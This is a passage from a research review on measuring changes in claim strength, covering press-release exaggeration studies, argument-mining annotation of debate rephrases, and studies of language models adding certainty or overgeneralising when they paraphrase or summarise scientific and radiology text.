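The Cardiff coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, with one point reserved for texts that made no relevant statement. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used a simpler scale with four levels: a statement of no relation, correlation, conditional cause and cause. A press release exaggerates if its claim rates higher on this scale than the claim in the article's abstract, and downplays if it rates lower.

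Readers divide the wordings differently. In four experiments reported in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017), people rated or ranked headlines by how much one thing caused the other. Their answers separated the wordings into three groups.

| Wording | Seven-point scale | Four-level ladder | Readers' grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
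| Wine is not related to cancer. | No relation | 0, no relation | – |
| Wine is associated with cancer. | Correlation | 1, correlation | Weakest |
| Wine is linked to cancer. | Ambiguous | 1, correlation | Weakest |
| Wine might increase cancer risk. | Conditional cause | 2, conditional cause | Weakest |
| Wine can increase cancer risk. | Can cause | 2, conditional cause | Middle |
| Wine increases cancer risk. | Cause | 3, cause | Strongest |

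The ladder separates "is associated with" from "might increase", though readers did not consistently distinguish them, and groups "might" with "can", though readers told them apart. When researchers recoded the 2011 university press releases using the distinctions readers make, the rate of causal exaggeration fell from 33% to 19%, but the association between press releases and news remained.

A model needs to know both what a phrase commits a speaker to and how strong a claim listeners take it to be. "Might cause" and "is associated with" commit a speaker to different things, and a careful opponent could object when the speaker switches between them. But if most listeners hear the two as equivalent, a model that interrupts a conversation to point out the switch will often seem pedantic.

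The bottom level of the ladder is also odd because a claim there, such as "Wine is not related to cancer", can be bold, and it contradicts the levels above it. A press release that changed this claim to "Wine is linked to cancer" would reverse the finding, but it would get the same label as one that only exaggerated.

### Scoring each text or comparing the pair

Wright and Augenstein took the Cardiff group's labels and recovered the original sentences for 663 pairs of abstracts and press releases. The press release exaggerated in 144 pairs, downplayed in 113 and matched the abstract in 406. They tried two ways of training a model to tell these apart. In the first, the model saw both sentences and chose a label for the pair. In the second, it rated each sentence's level of claim strength separately, and comparing the two levels gave the label.

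The researchers had few labelled examples, so they used pattern-exploiting training (PET), which turns labelling into filling in a blank. RoBERTa, a model already trained to predict missing words, read the scientists' claims and the reporters' claims, then completed a sentence that began "The reporters claims are". Words such as "preliminary" counted as evidence of downplaying, and words such as "mistaken" and "lies" as evidence of exaggeration. The trained models then labelled thousands of new pairs, and the researchers trained a final model on those pairs. They also extended PET to train on both tasks at once, and called this version MT-PET.

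The scores below are macro-F1, which measures how well a model finds the cases of each label without applying that label to other cases, averaged over the three labels. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answered "same" would score about 0.25.

| Training method | Pair labelled directly | Each sentence scored, then compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| PET | 0.39 | 0.57 |
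| MT-PET | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The results in the first column used 100 labelled pairs, and those in the second used 200 labelled sentences. MT-PET also used examples from the other task. With 4,500 labelled sentences, the second approach reached 0.61.

Scoring the sentences separately worked better, but Wright and Augenstein point out that the test favoured this method because the correct answers came from strength labels that experts had given each sentence separately. Some scoring errors also don't affect the result of the comparison. If a model places the abstract on level 0, its answer is "exaggerates" whichever higher level it gives the press release.

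Scoring each sentence separately is more error-prone when the strength of the claim hasn't changed. Suppose a model assigns 80% of sentences to the correct level and makes its mistakes independently. For two sentences on the same level, it gets both right only 64% of the time, so it could report a change in up to 36% of unchanged pairs. These rates are invented, but false reports of change are a real danger for a commitment record, where most restatements are harmless. The models also had the most trouble with direct causal claims, both when the two sentences were causal and when one was only conditional. A sensible design would label each claim as it comes in, then compare the two wordings side by side before flagging a change.

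### Finding the sentences to compare

Wright and Augenstein's tests started from sentences that people had already paired, but the claims in a conversation or a newspaper don't come paired. Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), splits the problem into finding texts that discuss the same information and then measuring how that information changed.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents SPICED, a dataset for the first step. Each of its 6,000 examples pairs a finding from a paper with a sentence from the news or a tweet. People with relevant degrees rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The researchers labelled the other 2,400 automatically because they were either obviously unrelated or nearly identical.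 Agreement between annotators was moderate (alpha of 0.52 to 0.57, depending on the field) after the researchers removed the least reliable annotators and replaced outlying labels.

Similar wording was a poor guide to whether two sentences said the same thing. A standard similarity model scored two sentences about the sweetener erythritol and body fat at 0.88 out of 1, but the annotators gave them the lowest possible rating. One sentence reported how much erythritol people had in their blood, and the other discussed why the results were credible. Another pair, about men whose antisocial behaviour went back to childhood, scored only 0.38 for similarity, but the annotators rated it 4.4 out of 5. A model that searched Joan's earlier turns for similar words could make both mistakes.

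Wright and colleagues used a model trained on SPICED to match 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news stories, then ran automatic detectors for exaggeration and certainty on the pairs. Journalists tended to downplay findings from abstracts and overstate those from limitations sections. They may be dropping the caveats, but the same pattern would appear if they wrote every finding with about the same moderate strength, because abstracts tend to be bolder than that and limitations sections more cautious.

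### One finding about magnesium

Wright and colleagues give a real example of how much the ladder leaves out. A paper reported that getting more dietary magnesium "is associated with" lower risks of four outcomes: diabetes, stroke, heart failure and death from any cause. A news story said the findings suggest that eating more magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". A tweet said "#Magnesium saves lives".

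On the four-level ladder, the paper is at level 1, the news story at level 2 and the tweet at level 3, so both the story and the tweet count as exaggerations. That seems right for the tweet, but the news story is harder to judge. It moves from an association to a possible cause, but it also adds "suggest" and "may" and replaces four named outcomes with unspecified benefits, so a single small benefit would make it true. The ladder reflects only the move from association to possible cause. It also doesn't account for the tweet dropping the word "dietary", which might lead readers to think the claim covers pills.

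Readers may not notice even the change that the ladder records. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) found that people who read that one thing is associated with a higher risk of another tended to conclude that the first causes the second. If the same holds for a reduced risk, many readers would already have understood the paper to say that magnesium prevents strokes.

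The ladder would also miss some of the shifts that matter most in an argument. If Joan retreated from "A four-day week raises output" to "A four-day week raised output at some firms in the trial", both claims would be at level 3. A checker based on the ladder would output "same" both for this retreat and for her later return to the first claim.

### Measuring several changes at once

Wührl and colleagues addressed part of this problem by labelling 800 closely matched pairs from SPICED for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In pilot studies, annotators who judged all four together agreed very little, so the researchers had them judge each one separately. For generality, annotators saw both texts and chose the more general one. For sensationalism, they saw four findings at a time and picked the most and the least sensational. A finding's score was the percentage of times it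 was picked as most sensational minus the percentage of times it was picked as least sensational.

The type of causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. Much of this wasn't exaggeration, since in news stories causal claims became stronger in only 14% of pairs and certainty rose in only 33%. Tweets were more general than the paper 67% of the time, compared with 43% for news stories.

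Some of the apparent changes are probably noise. Annotators labelled causality and certainty for each text separately and often disagreed about the same text, so two texts of equal strength could easily get different labels. The researchers gave more weight to reliable annotators, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Belem and colleagues ran an automatic evaluator on the human-written news in SPICED and found a certainty distortion in only 23.9% of it, compared with at least 44.3% when language models did the rewriting. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap between 60% and 23.9% is wide enough to cast doubt on any single estimate of how often people change a claim.

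Another difficulty with the generality labels is that a "more general" claim can be stronger or weaker. One of Wührl and colleagues' examples extends a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes, which commits the writer to more. Another replaces a reduced risk of stroke and diabetes with "has health benefits", which is vaguer and easier to defend. A model that tracks claim strength needs to distinguish the two, since a speaker may retreat by becoming vague.

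Automatic detection was only moderately successful. The best models trained for the task averaged a macro-F1 of 0.57 for causality and 0.47 for generality. Language models given the annotators' instructions and a few examples scored at most 0.46 and 0.33. These were small open models from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Wührl and colleagues then ran their trained models on more than 100,000 further pairs. In the models' predictions, tweets often changed the causal relation, while most news stories kept it. In the pairs that people had labelled, however, tweets and news stories strengthened causal claims about equally often. A check of 108 new pairs supported the models' accuracy, but the difference between the predictions and the human labels remains unexplained.

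### Comparing a claim with its evidence

More recent work judges claims from a single version of the text. *RIGOURATE* extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and used a panel of eight language models to find the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper. The models scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer reviewer's comments, which raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. This approach can detect an article that overstates its own results, which the press-release studies had to ignore.

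The score has had little human checking so far. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (alpha = 0.62). The score also combines two problems, because a claim can count as overstated if its wording is too bold or if the paper gives too little support for it. An author with a high score might therefore need to tone down the sentence or run another experiment.

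## Argument mining: restated claims in the 2016 US presidential debates

Revised papers and press releases can be compared with an earlier version, but in a spoken argument someone first has to work out which earlier statement a speaker is returning to and what the speaker is doing with it. Researchers in argument mining try to automate this kind of analysis, and they have annotated many hours of political debate by hand. One of the links they record is the rephrase, which would cover most of Joan's shifts.

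### Three ways to link two statements

Much of this work uses Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT), a scheme for mapping what people say in a dialogue and how their statements bear on each other. The Centre for Argument Technology's *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023) sets out the steps. Annotators cut a transcript into short units and keep the speaker's exact words for each. Next to each unit they write a full sentence that a stranger could understand without the context. They then link these sentences in three ways:

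- Inference: the speaker offers one statement as a reason to accept another.
- Conflict: the speaker offers one statement as an incompatible alternative to another.
- Rephrase: the speaker restates or reformulates a statement, without supporting it or conflicting with it.

Annotators record the link the speaker intended, even if the argument is bad. When Joan tells Peter, "All I'm saying is that some firms in the trial got at least as much done," she isn't offering this as a reason to believe her earlier claim about any staff. The two statements don't conflict either, because under the guide's test she could hold both without being incoherent. The remaining label is rephrase, so annotators who follow the speaker's intention will usually give an unannounced shift the same label as a harmless restatement.

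The annotator would map Joan's other options differently. If she said, "Fair enough, not any staff," the annotator could record that she agreed with Peter and that her new statement conflicts with her first one. If she said, "Some firms managed it, so any staff would," she would be making an inference, which Peter could attack.

A rephrase must change the content at least slightly. The Centre for Argument Technology's *Annotation Guidelines for Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2018) give an example from Hillary Clinton: "I want to invest in you. I want to invest in your family." The second sentence specifies what kind of investment she means. If the content stays the same, the second utterance is a repetition, and both utterances link to a single sentence on the map.

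This treatment of repetition hides some changes in certainty. Under both guides, annotators reduce "I think that A" to "A". If a speaker goes from "I think a four-day week raises output" to "A four-day week raises output", the map therefore records only a repetition. The transcript units still contain her exact words, so a checker could recover the change by comparing those units instead of the tidied sentences.

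### From "radical Islam" to "all Muslims"

The day after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the Democratic presidential candidates debated in Iowa. The American Presidency Project published the transcript as *Democratic Candidates Debate in Des Moines, Iowa* (2015). The moderator, John Dickerson, told Clinton that the Republican candidate Marco Rubio had said the attack showed "that we are at war with radical Islam", and asked whether she agreed with that description. "I don't think we're at war with Islam," Clinton replied, then added, "I don't think we're at war with all Muslims." She had begun to say that the war was with jihadists when Dickerson interrupted: "He didn't say all Muslims. He just said radical Islam."

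Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive*, find two rephrases in this reply. Clinton turns Rubio's "radical Islam" into "Islam", and then her own "Islam" into "all Muslims". Each rephrase changes the meaning, so neither is a paraphrase. Replacing an opponent's claim like this may be a straw man, a fallacy that *Straw man as misuse of rephrase* (2018) explores.

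The direction of the change is easy to get wrong because Clinton is denying these claims. "We are at war with all Muslims" is a stronger claim than "We are at war with radical Islam", so denying it is a weaker claim. Clinton's second denial doesn't contradict Rubio, since a country could be at war with radical Islam without being at war with all Muslims. A checker that reported an escalation because "Islam" became "all Muslims" would miss that Clinton's own claim had weakened.

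It is less clear whether she misrepresented Rubio. She never said that he had used the words "all Muslims". When she continued, she objected that such language could make Muslim countries think America was against Islam, when it needed them in its coalition. She may have been describing what listeners would hear, not what Rubio meant. Dickerson's interruption is consistent with either reading. He quoted the original words and asked about the phrase without accusing her of anything, and her answer made her objection clearer.

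### How often speakers restate a claim

The largest collection of dialogue annotated in this way is QT30, which covers 30 episodes of the BBC's *Question Time*, a programme on which members of the public question a panel of politicians and other public figures. Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues (2022) report that 42.6% of its 10,818 links between statements were rephrases, 48% were inferences and 9.4% were conflicts. In 3,557 of the 4,637 rephrases, speakers restated their own words.

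Roughly 900 of the links in the total connect an answer to its question, which IAT also labels as rephrase, so they aren't restated claims in the ordinary sense. The share of rephrases also depends on the setting. Younis and colleagues cite an earlier study of six collections in which rephrases averaged 23% of links. Even so, QT30 has more than two rephrases for every minute of television. A model that asked about each one would interrupt too often to hold a conversation, and these counts don't show how many rephrases changed the strength of a claim.

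The earlier study classed 63% of its rephrases as specification, where the restatement is narrower than the original, and 23% as generalisation, where it is broader. Neither label determines which statement is stronger. *Analysing Language of the Dynamics of Ethos and Emotions in Rephrased Arguments* (Budzynska, Koszowy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from another Democratic debate. The moderator Anderson Cooper told Lincoln Chafee, "You've been a Republican," and Chafee answered, "I was a liberal Republican." His version is more specific and also stronger, because anyone who was a liberal Republican was a Republican. Joan's claim also becomes more specific when she changes "any staff" to "some firms in the trial", but it gets weaker. The entailment check that works for revised papers would tell these cases apart.

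### What listeners make of a restatement

Younis and colleagues ran three experiments on how people respond to specifications and generalisations. They recruited native English speakers online and showed each of them 32 short statements, based on real examples from debates. The first sentence of a statement stayed the same for everyone, while the second varied. In one case, the first sentence said that drones can make very discriminating strikes. The second sentence was one of the following:

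- a specification, that the technology can hit hostile vehicles much more precisely than before
- a generalisation, that it can conduct warfare much more precisely than before
- a neutral sentence, that this is what can be said about these weapons at this point
- an argument, that investing in drones would benefit industry

One group rated how persuasive each statement was, another how trustworthy the speaker seemed, and a third how similar the two sentences were in content. All three groups used a slider that appears to have run from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

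| Second sentence | Persuasiveness (180 people) | Trustworthiness (179 people) | Similarity (93 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 46.95 | 51.44 | 30.16 |
| Specification | 49.17 | 53.80 | 67.14 |
| Generalisation | 47.16 | 52.07 | 70.68 |
| Argument | 50.77 | 51.07 | 33.54 |

The effects on persuasion and trust were small. Specification raised persuasiveness by 2.2 points over a neutral sentence. This difference was statistically significant, but Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, did not give it substantial support. Specification also raised trust by 2.4 points, and the evidence for this effect was stronger. Generalisation did no better than the neutral sentence on either measure. The neutral sentences had little content, so part of the difference may come from speakers losing credit for padding.

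Younis and colleagues suggest that a specification works like an argument that listeners don't recognise as one, so they are less guarded. The similarity ratings only partly fit this explanation. People rated generalisations as even closer to the original claim than specifications were, so if restatements gained force by seeming to make the same point, generalisations should have gained at least as much.

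The similarity ratings matter more for tracking claim strength. People judged hitting hostile vehicles and conducting warfare to be close to the original point about strikes, although the three claims cover different things. A listener who thinks a restatement is close to the original may well miss a change in scope. The experiment didn't test this directly, because nobody asked the participants which sentence claimed more. They also read the two sentences together, with no objection in between, whereas Peter would have to remember Joan's wording from half an hour earlier.

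### Sorting restatements with language models

Uberna, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *On Theoretically-Driven LLM Agents for Multi-Dimensional Discourse Analysis*, tested whether language models could tell kinds of rephrase apart. They used US2016, a collection of three televised debates from the 2016 presidential campaign and Reddit comments about them. Two annotators took 464 pairs of statements that earlier annotators had linked as rephrases and assigned each pair to one of six categories.

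The examples below are slightly shortened. The last column isn't part of the researchers' scheme, but follows from comparing the two wordings.

| Category | First statement | Second statement | Change in claim strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De-intensification | Anderson Cooper is really doing a great job. | Cooper is not bad at all. | Weaker in degree |
| Intensification | Anderson Cooper is really doing a great job. | Cooper is killing it. | Stronger in degree |
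| Specification | There is nothing to be impressed with about Hillary. | Nothing, other than her ambition and her pandering. | Weaker in scope, though more hostile |
| Generalisation | Trump is not answering the question. | Trump never did answer it. | Stronger in scope |
| Other | Cutting mics should totally be a thing. | I wish the organisers would make it part of the debate. | Perhaps weaker, since a demand becomes a wish |
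| No rephrase | Tariffs will cause companies to reopen plants. | We have to stop them from leaving. | Two different claims |

The first four categories roughly cover changes in degree and scope. There is no separate category for changes in certainty or for changes from association to cause.

The experiment compared a single model classifying each pair with a group of four copies discussing it. In the group, one copy described how the statements were related, another argued for a category, a third looked for problems, and a fourth led the discussion and decided. Both setups ran with and without retrieval, which let the models look up passages from a small library of papers on argumentation theory and rephrasing. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, a small model well behind today's best. The test covered 401 of the 464 pairs, and the scores are macro-F1, the same average over categories used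 for the press releases above.

| | Without retrieved theory | With retrieved theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Four agents | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Retrieval helped far more than discussion. It added 0.27 for the single agent and 0.29 for the group, while going from one agent to four added only 0.11 without retrieval and 0.13 with it. Uberna and colleagues suggest that discussion and theory strengthen each other, but the evidence is a difference of 0.02 between these gains, measured on 401 pairs with no estimate of the error. The published scores for four agents without retrieval are also inconsistent, since the six category scores average about 0.35 but the reported average is 0.38.

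The best system did well on generalisation (F1 0.81) and intensification (0.77) but poorly on "other" (0.30). In one pair, Clinton was first described as "kicking Bernie Sanders' ass" and then only as winning in this debate. The annotators labelled this de-intensification, but the system labelled it intensification, an error Uberna and colleagues attribute to the idiom. F1 counts this like any other wrong label, but it could be serious for anyone tracking claim strength, because a model that made this mistake would challenge a speaker for overclaiming just after they had weakened their claim.

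### A score against disputed labels

The two annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.36 overall, and ranged from 0.17 for "other" to 0.48 for specification. This agreement is low, though somewhat higher than that of Tan and Lee's crowd workers on revised papers. Uberna and colleagues don't explain how they chose a final label when the annotators disagreed, or why they left 63 pairs out of the test.

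F1 and kappa measure different things, so the system's 0.67 can't be compared directly with the annotators' kappa. The paper also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is closer to kappa because both are 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement. The best system scored 0.64, so it seems to have agreed with the final labels more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

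That is possible even if the system has no special insight. Suppose each annotator knows the right category for 60% of pairs and guesses the rest, using each category about as often as it really occurs. If they guess independently, their kappa will be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which matches the real figure. A flawless system scored against one annotator's labels would reach only 0.6, because it would lose points wherever that annotator had guessed wrong. On this simple model, a system could score much higher than 0.64 only by learning the annotator's habits, including the mistakes. A flawless system's limit would be higher if the annotators settled their disagreements through careful discussion, or if the 63 missing pairs were the most disputed ones.

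The retrieved papers could easily have taught the models such habits. According to Uberna and colleagues, the library included the work on which they based their annotation scheme. All the agents had rules for the categories, but those with retrieval could also consult something close to the annotators' manual. Giving a model the manual is reasonable, since human annotators need one too, but the gain may then show only that detailed instructions help, not that grounding in argumentation theory is "necessary", as the paper concludes. A fairer comparison would give the other agents longer definitions and a few worked examples, or test all the agents on debates labelled by a different team.

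The library may even have contained some of the test pairs. Uberna and colleagues name the paper by Budzynska and colleagues as one source of the retrieved theory, and that paper takes examples from the same debates and Reddit threads. In one, a Reddit user complains that Trump isn't answering the question about how to bring jobs back, and another replies that "he never did". This appears to be the pair under generalisation in the table above. But Budzynska and colleagues say the reply intensifies the attack on Trump, which might have led an agent that found this passage away from the expected answer. It is therefore unclear whether the overlap raised the scores.

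Two researchers worked on both papers, so the different labels don't come from unrelated schools of thought. Both labels are reasonable, because "never" extends the claim to more occasions and makes the criticism harsher. Budzynska and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with an invented example in which "The campaign was aggressive" becomes "the campaign was very aggressive but with no systematic obstructions". The new version is stronger in degree, but it also rules out one kind of aggression. Requiring annotators to choose one category for such pairs creates disagreement that separate questions about degree, scope and certainty might avoid.

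### Finding the earlier claim

Uberna and colleagues gave their system ready-made pairs of statements. A full debate has far more pairs to choose from. The map of a *Question Time* episode contains 500 to 1,000 statements, and even 500 form about 125,000 possible pairs, of which annotators link only a few hundred.

The 2024 DialAM competition asked research teams to find these links automatically. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KNOWCOMP POKEMON Team at DialAM-2024*, trained one model to decide whether two statements were related and another to classify the relation as inference, conflict or rephrase. Their system scored an F1 of 0.31 on one official measure, the best result of any team, and 0.36 on another. The models were small, and current ones would probably do better, but the scores show that the task is much easier when people match the statements first.

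Even a good system trained on this material might struggle to link Joan's remark about overtime to her original claim, which she made half an hour earlier. Annotators divided each episode into excerpts of 150 to 250 words, or a minute or two of speech, and over 90% of the links in QT30 join statements within the same excerpt. They looked for longer links in a separate pass and found few, so a model would have few such examples to learn from.

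The pairs also don't show whether the speaker acknowledged the change, which is what separates an honest revision from an unannounced shift. An annotator would split Joan's honest reply to Peter into units, with "Fair enough, not any staff" in one and the claim about some firms in the next. Comparing only the second unit with her first claim would give essentially the same pair as in the dishonest version. None of the six categories records the acknowledgment either.

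The conflict links are only partly useful for finding speakers who openly change their minds. Of the 976 conflicts in QT30, 636 are between two statements by the same speaker, but such a conflict can also arise when a speaker rejects someone else's claim. In an example from Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, the journalist Mehdi Hasan reported official guidance that Afghan asylum seekers could safely be returned to Kabul, and then called it absurd. The map records this as a conflict between two of his own statements, although he never endorsed the guidance. To recognise a real revision, a model would need information about whose claim the speaker was reporting, what objection came before the change and whether the speaker admitted that anything had changed.

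## Models that remove hedges when they rewrite

A language model can change a claim when it paraphrases a document, even though its input includes the original and its user usually wants the same claim in different words. In one radiology report, a radiologist wrote that the extra space behind a patient's breastbone could be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other explanations. When Belem and colleagues had Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrase the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease without any hedge. A clinician who read only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had raised as one possibility.

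### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues measure how often this happens. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, then the change between an original text x₀ and the model's version x₁ is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀).

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. A model's certainty distortion (CD) on a set of texts is the share of its rewrites that change certainty in either direction:

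CD = (number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0) / (number of rewrites).

The measure counts changes without regard to their size, so a slight shift in tone counts as much as going from "may" to "is".

Nobody can observe c(x) directly. Earlier classifiers scored each text separately, but their scores bunched together near the top of the scale. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the liver matters in a certain disease. Changing the verb to "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar problem when it scored texts one at a time.

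The researchers therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. It is given them as Text A and Text B, writes out its reasoning about the words that signal certainty, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then repeats this with the order reversed, because judge models can favour a text for its position. If both answers favour the same text, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The two orders gave conflicting answers for 7% to 18% of the rewritten scientific findings, depending on the model and task. Wright and Augenstein had more success scoring sentences separately, but they needed only four broad levels, whereas the texts here may differ in certainty because of a single adverb.

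The researchers tested the judge against the answers of the 129 readers mentioned earlier, who each compared 20 of 240 pairs of texts. They measured how well each person's answers matched the average of everyone else's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47, so the judge is a better guide to the typical reader than a randomly chosen reader is. That is a modest standard because the readers often disagreed, and with a correlation of 0.47, the judge could easily be wrong about any particular rewrite.

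An earlier version of the judge, which could answer only A, B or tie, was also tested on examples with known answers. It recognised 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it, but it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. Some of those pairs may really have differed, because the researchers agreed poorly with each other about such pairs (kappa of 0.22). Even so, a distortion rate of 12% or 13% could be mostly noise.

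### How often models changed the certainty

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings from SPICED, the collection of papers matched with news and tweets, and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences came from a pool selected for sounding uncertain. Models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also paraphrased and simplified the radiology sentences. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

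| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology text, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, the highest ratio of any model.

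News style accounts for many of the increases in claim strength. In one paper, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude's news version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Claims also became stronger in plain paraphrases. Gemini changed "may be" to "is" in a sentence saying that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time.

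The 75% figure includes every difference the judge called slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, distortion in news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The stricter count is probably the better guide for someone who reads one rewrite once. It changes the frequency of the changes more than their direction, since four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases.

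Belem and colleagues tested whether models write everything in the same moderately confident tone, which would strengthen cautious sentences and weaken bold ones. They ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain sentences. Shortening explains part of the effect, since hedges take up words. But several models also raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

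Larger models did not reliably do better. In news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1% of the time, about as often as its nano version. 15.1% of GPT-5.4's rewrites sounded more certain than the original, which leaves about 31% that sounded less certain. GPT-5.4 usually made claims sound weaker, while Claude usually made them sound stronger, so a correction that made every model more cautious would make GPT-5.4 worse.

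### Summaries that claim more than the study

A summary can keep its hedges and still cover too many cases. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for three kinds of broader claim:

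- The summary describes a whole category where the study described particular people. A trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- The summary changes the past tense to the present. Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats in one study. In ChatGPT's version, it "does not significantly increase" them.
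- The summary turns a finding into advice. Results "supporting the use of" a Mediterranean diet became a statement that doctors and patients should consider it.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, so university press officers might have been a less demanding comparison.

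Models differed widely in how often they made broad generalisations when summarising 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts contained one, compared with 19 of the summaries by Claude 2, 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41 by ChatGPT-4.5, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3 70B. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained a broad generalisation twice as often as the abstracts did. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's narrowly reached it with only one more such summary.

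The coding is strict in much the same way as the certainty measure. DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery counted as an overgeneralisation although it kept both the word "associated" and the limit to adults with obesity. The most visible change was from "was" to "is". Counting only larger changes would probably lower these rates too. But many of the broader claims still contained words like "suggests" or "may", so a checker that looked only at certainty would have missed them.

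### Instructions and temperature

Telling a model to be careful reduces distortion but does not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues prompted models rewriting scientific text to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these instructions lowered average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the upward tendency, making increases and decreases roughly equally common. A user who checked the average change would see no bias, although about four in ten rewrites were still distorted.

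Peters and Chin-Yee tried a more general instruction, not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it nearly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. The number in DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, although the number in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. They tentatively suggest that the prompt worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The prompt also didn't say which inaccuracies to avoid, which may matter, although equally general instructions in the other study didn't have this effect.

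The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, it always takes the likeliest next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9% to 20% at 0, mostly because more rewrites stated claims with greater certainty. The studies used different models and tasks, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope while Belem and colleagues measured certainty. A temperature that preserves scope may not preserve certainty, so no single setting is a safe general recommendation.

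### Newer models writing research reports

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest follow-up on newer models, and it examines a harder task, in which systems search the web and write long reports with citations. The scoring method extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for support, another searches them for limits and contrary findings, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (a fair statement of the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

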